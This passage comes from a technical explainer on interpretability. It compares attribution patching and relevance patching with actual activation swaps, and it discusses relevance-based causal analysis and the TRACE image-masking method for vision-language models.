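Small calculations show when each estimate comes close to an actual swap. The table uses the product, the fourth output of the normalization example, and a single GELU. The relevance coefficients come from the equal split, the constant standard deviation and the identity rule:

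| Swap | Actual change | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product: a from 2 to 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Normalization: fourth number from 3 to 3.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Normalization: fourth number from 3 to 1 | −1.58 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Normalization: first number from 1 to 3 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.5 |
| GELU: z from 1 to 0 | −0.84 | −1.08 | −0.84 |

The gradient is accurate for small changes and exact for a change in one factor of a product. The relevance coefficients are more accurate for larger swaps that involve normalization, where the gradient can miss an effect completely. For GELU, the identity rule is exact when the replacement is zero. The equal split keeps the total correct when dividing up an output, but it underestimates the effect of swapping one factor by half.

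Neither estimate detects a ReLU unit that the swap would switch on. If the unit's input rises from −1 to 2, its output rises from 0 to 2, but both the gradient and the relevance coefficient at −1 are zero. Both methods can narrow thousands of activations to a shortlist, which a researcher should then check with actual swaps.

### Forecasts and pictures with text

By 2026, researchers were also using relevance to study relationships in data. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* trains a transformer to forecast and averages the absolute relevance of each input over many examples. The paper uses this average in place of the input's average squared gradient, assuming that one increases with the other.

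That assumption can fail because relevance measures how much an input contributes to the output, while the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to that input. The two can rank inputs differently even in a linear model, although in that case rescaling the inputs to a common size makes the rankings agree.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are a harder case because their answers depend on the picture and the text together. Gu and colleagues believe that gradients through the part of the model that processes the picture do not reliably show what influences the answer. Their method, TRACE, searches for sets of image regions by running the model on many masked pictures, keeping the masks with the highest scores and sampling new masks that resemble them.

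TRACE was tested on RePOPE, a benchmark that checks whether models report objects that are not in the picture. Applying a single mask corrected 94.44% of the cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.00% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. These rates show that the selected regions affect the answer. They do not directly compare TRACE with relevance maps, and TRACE's search has the advantage of using the model's own response to choose each mask. It also works without access to the model's weights, which every gradient or relevance method requires.
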